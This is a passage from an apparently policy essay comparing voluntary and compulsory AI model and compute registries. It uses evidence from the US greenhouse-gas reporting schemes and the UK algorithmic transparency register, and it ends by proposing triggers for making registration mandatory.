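| 1997 | 162 | 1,288 | 95 |
| 2000 | 236 | 2,089 | 211 |
| 2003 | 234 | 2,188 | 268 |

Membership more than doubled in six years and then stopped growing. The registry still looked active because existing members kept adding projects and claiming larger reductions. Someone who judged the registry by the last column would have seen steady progress until 2003.

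Mergers between power companies explain part of the flat period, because a merged company often sent one report where there had been two. But most of the power companies that would ever report did so in the registry's first year, when 95 reported, compared with 98 in 2003. Nearly all the growth came from other industries.

Coverage was low throughout. Only 120 of the 234 organisations calculated emissions for their whole business in 2003, which totalled 889 million tonnes. The Energy Information Administration reports this as about 14% of the US total, but it is 13% of the agency's own national figure of 6,936 million tonnes.

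This is decent evidence that a voluntary registry can level off far below full coverage. But the registry offered its members little beyond recognition and a hope of future credits, and a scheme with a real gatekeeper might have levelled off much higher. The second premise is therefore convincing only where no gatekeeper could get companies to register, as with models they use only internally.

### Members who reported reductions while their emissions rose

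The third premise is that the missing participants are the important ones. Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, studied the electric utilities in the 1605(b) registry, and their results largely contradict this premise.

They first modelled how a company would decide how much to cut its emissions and what to disclose, given the economic and political gains from each. They then compared utilities' reported reductions with their actual emissions. As a group, participants reported reductions even though their emissions rose, while non-participants' emissions fell. Participation had no significant effect on changes in a company's carbon intensity (its emissions relative to its output).

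The University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007), a press release on an earlier version of the study, gives more of the design. The researchers used eight years of registry reports and checked them against the detailed fuel-use data that utilities must file with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Of 550 reports, 323, or 59%, came with an actual increase in emissions. (The release also describes this as about 60% of companies, but the count is of reports.)

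Companies could truthfully report reductions while their total emissions rose. A company could report on single projects and leave out the rest of its business. It could measure a reduction against any year from 1987 to 1990, against the average of those years, or against an estimate of what would have happened without the project. Suppose a utility emitted 10 million tonnes in 1990 and emits 12 million now, but would be emitting 13 million if it had not improved a nuclear plant and so burned less coal. It could report a reduction of 1 million tonnes, even though its emissions have risen by 2 million. In 2003, 97% of the direct reductions in the registry relied on this kind of hypothetical comparison.

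The companies that joined tended to be large and under strong regulatory pressure. The role of environmental groups is less clear. The 2007 version found that participants were more likely to be in states where many people belonged to such groups, while the published study found that pressure from the groups made participation less likely. The published result is probably more reliable because it was peer reviewed. Kim and Lyon take it to mean that the groups regarded the programme as greenwash.

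So the large, growing emitters joined this registry and chose what to report. The companies that stayed out weren't the worst polluters. An AI registry could have the same problem if developers may choose which models to enter. A developer could file nine excellent entries for small models, leave out its largest one, and still appear in every list of members.

In a draft paper, *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US*, Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (2007) found slightly better results among manufacturers. They linked 83 of the registry's 383 participants to confidential census records and compared the resulting 1,791 plants with similar plants that hadn't taken part. Participants spent 4–8% less on electricity for at least three years, but their fuel spending showed no reliable change. Energy bills are only a rough guide to emissions. A registry that doesn't change behaviour may still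 be a good record, but this one was a poor record of the emissions people most wanted to know about.

The third premise could still be true of AI, depending on what the registry is for. If the aim is to rule out hidden training runs, unregistered chips matter whoever owns them, and the registry would fail if one large owner, such as Meta, stayed out, even if everyone else had joined. If the aim is to let buyers look up models, a missing university model matters very little.

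If the law requires registration, officials can treat an unregistered cluster as a breach, ask the chip maker who bought the chips, and penalise the owner. Under a voluntary scheme they can do none of this, even after they find the cluster. It is still partly true that anyone determined to hide a training run will ignore a law as readily as an invitation to register, and Hadfield and colleagues accepted this when they proposed a national registry.

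### What the greenhouse-gas mandate added

The Department of Energy first tried to repair the voluntary registry. In 2002 President George W. Bush asked for better measurement and verification. The department's *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2006) then required participating companies to report reductions for the whole company, where before they could pick their best projects.

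The repair was also meant to let companies earn credits for early reductions that they could use under a later cap on emissions, according to *CEI Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations* (Lewis, 2025), written for an advocacy group that opposes the rules. A company that expects such credits has much more reason to record its reductions than its total emissions. In 2025, the Department of Energy proposed to rescind the reporting, certification and verification parts of the 2006 rules.

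Meanwhile, Congress had told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to create a compulsory programme, and its first reports covered 2010. Broadly, it applies to sites that emit at least 25,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year and to suppliers of fuels and industrial gases whose products would release that much, according to J. J. Keller's *EPA extends 2025 GHG reporting deadline* (2026). Chemnick (2026) writes in *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* that about 8,200 large emitters must report. That number isn't directly comparable with the voluntary registry's 234 members, because those members were organisations, some of which own dozens of sites.

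Shares of emissions are easier to compare. Officials usually estimate that the programme covers 85–90% of US emissions, but this includes what customers emit when they burn the suppliers' fuel. Sites that report their own emissions account for a little under half of the national total. The like-for-like increase is therefore from 13% to a little under 50%.

The remaining coverage comes from reporting further up the supply chain. A petrol company can report emissions for millions of drivers at once, so drivers don't have to report their own. Chip makers could similarly report on behalf of the owners of AI chips. A law that covered only developers would miss any owner who bought chips for another purpose but could switch them to training.

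Compulsory disclosure also seems to have changed behaviour. Tomar's *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* finds that detailed public disclosure can reduce emissions, partly because companies compare themselves with their peers. Tomar is less sure that measuring emissions and reporting them only to the regulator has this effect. A confidential AI registry might therefore inform officials without making any developer more careful.

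The mandate has proved less secure than its coverage suggests. In September 2025, EPA proposed to end reporting for 46 source categories after the 2024 reporting year (EPA, 2026). In February 2026, EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved the deadline for the 2025 reports from March to 30 October, by which time the agency hoped to have finished the repeal. Members of a voluntary registry at least chose to join, but a compulsory registry can lose most of its coverage through a single rule change.

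EPA (2025) gave cost as the reason, claiming that ending the programme would save businesses up to $2.4 billion. The agency was arguing for repeal, so this is unlikely to be an underestimate. Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Proposes to Eliminate Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program*, a law firm's note, says that many companies could save hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, but also warns of gaps in the data that investors and regulators use. Whether the savings justify those gaps depends on how valuable the data is, and supporters and opponents of climate policy disagree about that. The fourth premise has the same problem for AI, because people who think that advanced models could cause a catastrophe will accept costs that others find absurd.

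### A register of government algorithms

The UK has tried both voluntary and mandatory registration with one register. In November 2021, its government published the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for public bodies to describe how their algorithmic tools work and affect decisions about people. Public anger over an algorithm that estimated school exam grades in 2020 was one reason for wanting such a record.

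The register began as a voluntary scheme. According to the UK team's entry in OECD OPSI, a collection of public-sector innovations, the team ran pilots in the first half of 2022 and then published six records from central government, police forces and regulators. In 2025 the records became compulsory for central government departments and their attached public bodies. By spring 2026 the register held 125 records, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI site.

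That is a 21-fold increase, but not all of it is due to the mandate. The six records date from the pilots, so the increase includes whatever public bodies added voluntarily in the following years. The better evidence is that the government kept its promise to publish, by the end of 2025, records of every relevant tool that departments had identified as of March that year. That total leaves out any tools the departments overlooked.

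This supports only half of the fourth premise. The mandate raised coverage, but the record doesn't show what the work cost. The mandate was also unusually easy to impose, because the register covers government bodies that use algorithms, not the companies that develop them, so ministers were giving orders to their own staff. A department can't move abroad to avoid registering, and it has no competitors who could profit from what it discloses. The mandate also doesn't cover police forces, although some took part in the pilots and their tools can seriously affect people.

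Australian federal agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), from the Australian research centre ADM+S, reports that many of these statements were hard to find or had little substance. In terms of the earlier formula, a mandate can raise the share of bodies that file without raising the share of filings that contain the needed information.

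### How the threat of a law changes the decision

A government may not have to pass a law to get some of its effect. Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli analysed this in 1998 as a bargain between a regulator and a polluting firm. If they don't agree on a voluntary measure, a law follows with some probability p. The firm will accept a voluntary measure if

cost of the voluntary measure ≤ p × cost of the law

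Suppose a registration law would cost a developer 10 units in audits and legal work. If the developer thinks the law has a 20% chance of passing, it will accept a voluntary scheme that costs up to 2 units to avoid the law, which might be enough for a contact list. At 90%, it will accept a cost of up to 9 units, which might be enough for nearly everything the law would have required.

The equation gives only the most a firm would agree to. The regulator also prefers a modest agreement to a small chance of a law, so a firm that bargains well may agree to much less. Segerson and Miceli found that the effect on the environment could be good or bad, depending on the strength of the threat, who has the bargaining power, and how expensive it is for the government to raise money. The effect is bad when a weak agreement replaces a law that would have passed anyway.

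The threat of a law is weaker when it applies to many developers, because each can avoid the law without registering if enough others register. Suppose officials tell ten developers that they will drop the bill if eight register. Each developer would lose a net 4 by registering and 10 under the law. Once eight have joined, the other two, which could easily be the largest, avoid the law and lose nothing. If only seven have joined, an eighth gains by registering only if it thinks the law would otherwise have more than a 40% chance of passing.

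Officials can avoid this by threatening each developer separately. If the law would exempt only registered developers from its heavier duties, no developer could rely on others to register in its place. Alternatively, officials could make the bill's withdrawal depend on the share of compute registered instead of the number of developers.

Evidence from older schemes fits the theory loosely. Morgenstern and colleagues review studies of 33/50, a US programme in which companies volunteered to cut releases of toxic chemicals. One study found that the programme worked, and its designers could rely on an implied threat of regulation. Climate Challenge, a programme for electric utilities, had no measurable effect on emissions, and the researchers who studied it suspected this was because there was no such threat. However, a later study of 33/50 found that the good result for the chemical industry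 reversed when the analysis excluded two chemicals that the law was already phasing out, so the law may explain part of the programme's apparent success.

### Joining to prevent a stronger rule

Industry can also use a voluntary scheme to prevent a law. In a model published by John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett in 2000, people who want regulation have to spend time and money campaigning for it, so companies can improve their behaviour just enough that campaigning is no longer worthwhile.

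Here is a simplified version for a registry. A law would be worth 10 to its supporters. A campaign for it costs them 3 and succeeds half the time. If a voluntary registry already gives them v, a campaign is worthwhile when

0.5 × (10 − v) > 3, so v < 4

The industry therefore has to offer a registry worth only 4 out of 10. If the cost of campaigning fell to 1, it would have to offer one worth 8. Maxwell and colleagues found some support for this in data on US toxic releases. Companies cut their releases more where more people belonged to conservation groups, which the researchers used as a measure of the threat of regulation.

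The supporters may be better off with the voluntary registry. Their campaign would have had an expected value of 2 without it, and now they get 4 and don't have to campaign. Maxwell and colleagues also identified conditions under which everyone gains from such an arrangement.

But in their model, companies can supply any amount of the benefit, which isn't always true of registries. A public list of developers and their telephone numbers might satisfy enough voters to end the campaign for mandatory registration. That list wouldn't help an inspector who needs to account for every large cluster, and the inspector would then have fewer allies in seeking a complete one.

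Some signs probably indicate that a voluntary registry is designed to prevent a law. Companies propose it when a bill is moving forward, it lacks the fields the bill would require, and the companies ask for stricter rules to be withdrawn in return. Each sign could have an innocent explanation. For example, a pending bill also makes companies think about a problem they had neglected.

### What support for binding rules shows

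In 2026 Amodei called for coordination on the pace of AI progress, and OpenAI called for common standards. These statements don't show that Anthropic or OpenAI would support a compulsory registry of training compute.

Such statements may be sincere even if the companies don't act on their own. In the earlier example of an open registry, each developer lost by joining alone but gained if all ten joined, so any of them could refuse to register voluntarily and still honestly ask for a law requiring all of them to register.

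The same statement can also come from less public-spirited motives. A large company can pay for compliance more easily than a start-up that might compete with it. It may also want a single national rule to replace stricter state laws. And after a summer of alarming incidents, calling for regulation was an easy way to look responsible. Outsiders can't tell from a speech which motive is behind it, since any of them would lead a company to say much the same thing.

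They could learn more from what a company does with a particular bill. Supporting a bill that contains a compute field, leaves state laws in place and applies to the company's own internal models would be fairly strong evidence. Giving officials the compute figure in confidence while the bill was pending would be too. The White House accord is weak evidence either way, because its reported terms don't require a registry.

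### The case for waiting

Critics of compulsory registration usually object that it burdens small firms. A requirement that costs $300,000 a year would take a tenth of the income of a start-up earning $3 million, but it would add only about 0.2% to the $138 million that a training run of 10^26 FLOP might cost in rented chips. Belfield therefore argues for thresholds based on compute. Only a few companies can do the largest runs, and they do one or two a year, so a high threshold exempts nearly everyone else. This argument weakens if developers find ways to build dangerous models with less compute, because officials would then have to lower the threshold to cover them.

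Writing a registry's fields into law is a more serious difficulty, because the fields can become outdated. Power companies measure a tonne of carbon dioxide much as they did in 2010, but a form written for AI in 2023 would have missed most of the compute that developers now use for reinforcement learning and long answers. Lawmakers can let an office set and change the fields, as New York seems to have done. Companies will then worry about what the office might add later, and a court may decide that it has added too much.

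A voluntary phase is useful even if it never reaches high coverage. According to Morgenstern and colleagues, the Energy Information Administration credited the 1605(b) greenhouse-gas registry with teaching staff at large companies to estimate their emissions and with exposing accounting problems that any later scheme would have to solve. An AI registry could similarly settle whether developers should count the compute of merged models or of models that write training text. A dozen cooperative members would be enough for this. It shouldn't take long, although sixteen years passed between the first year of voluntary greenhouse-gas reporting and the first year of mandatory reporting.

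The risk of leaks is another reason for caution, because compulsory registration would put every large developer's secrets in one office. McKernon and colleagues ask for a registry that is "pragmatically confidential and secure", but this phrase describes the goal more than how to reach it. In one safer design, the developer would keep the sensitive part of its entry and give the office only a hash of it. In an investigation, the developer would have to produce the original, and officials could recompute the hash to check that nobody had altered it. Thieves who broke into the office would get only the hashes. However, officials couldn't compile statistics from the figures that developers kept to themselves.

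Relocation is a real risk for a single state and a smaller one for a large market. A company can train in Texas to avoid New York's registry, but it still has to register if it wants New York customers. Leaving the United States would be much harder, since over 70% of the world's AI compute is there and new data centres take a long time to build. The companies most able to move are those that sell nothing locally and keep their models internal, and they are also the most important ones for a registry of training runs to include.

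Finally, a mandate can protect established companies from new competitors. This is a minor problem if registering means only giving notice, because no official can hold up a newcomer. It becomes a major problem if companies must get permission instead. Belfield thinks this change could happen in stages, starting with compulsory risk assessments. A legislature that wants only a registry can write into the law that an honest, complete entry never delays a training run. A later legislature could remove that provision, but it would have to do so publicly.

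These objections apply much less to records of chips than to records of models. A chip's serial number and owner are simple facts that reveal few trade secrets, and the fields to record won't change much. Delay is also a bigger problem for chips, because they are hard to trace once resold. If the world's stock of chips keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a registry that starts two years late will have nearly seven times as many existing chips to find.

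### Triggers for making registration compulsory

A government can start with a voluntary scheme and announce in advance what would trigger a change of course. Developers then face a credible threat, and officials will find it harder to redefine success later. People outside the industry must be able to observe the triggers. The numbers below are judgements, and a government would want to adjust them after a pilot.

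| Use | Make registration compulsory if | Keep it voluntary if |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency contact | The developer of a widely used model still gives no contact after a direct request | Developers answer test calls, day and night |
| Buyers' look-up | After two years, fewer than 90% of sampled purchases involve registered models, and large buyers won't make registration a condition | Coverage is above 90%, or buyers' conditions are still raising it |
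| Tracing a model's origins | Repositories ask for the parent model, but investigators still can't trace most of a random sample | Repositories' own rules and comparison tests fill most gaps |
| Statistics on compute | Audits show that missing developers differ enough to change the trend | Registry figures and outside estimates agree within their margins of error |
| Ruling out hidden runs | Any owner with enough chips for the run in question declines to register them | The government only needs leads for its investigators, not proof |

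The figure for buyers would be easy to measure. If an auditor takes a random sample of 400 purchases and finds that 90% involved registered models, the true share is probably within three percentage points of that. The sample should include purchases from small suppliers, because leaving them out would repeat the mistake of counting only the famous models.

Two further triggers apply to every use. The first is a plateau in coverage, for example if it rises by less than two percentage points in each of two consecutive years and is still below the required level. The number of entries can't be used to detect a plateau, because the greenhouse-gas registry's count of projects kept rising after its membership had stopped growing. The second trigger is selective reporting. If audits find that more than one member in ten has left out a model it should have entered, the registry needs rules with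 penalties, because recruiting more members won't fix the problem.

When the aim is to rule out hidden training runs, there is little point in waiting for voluntary registration to plateau, since one large owner's refusal is enough to make it inadequate. But one country's law can't cover the world's chips, so the fourth premise remains the weak one in this case. A national mandate would supply part of what an international agreement needs, but it wouldn't by itself prove that no hidden run exists.

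Even after a trigger, a government should not make registration mandatory until it is ready to run the registry. It needs enough staff to check entries and pursue those who don't file, a secure way to store secrets, and a set of fields that members have filled in consistently for at least a year. Without enough staff, it would probably repeat the failures of the clinical-trial law. It would do better to keep registration voluntary until it has hired them, and to publish a target date for doing so.
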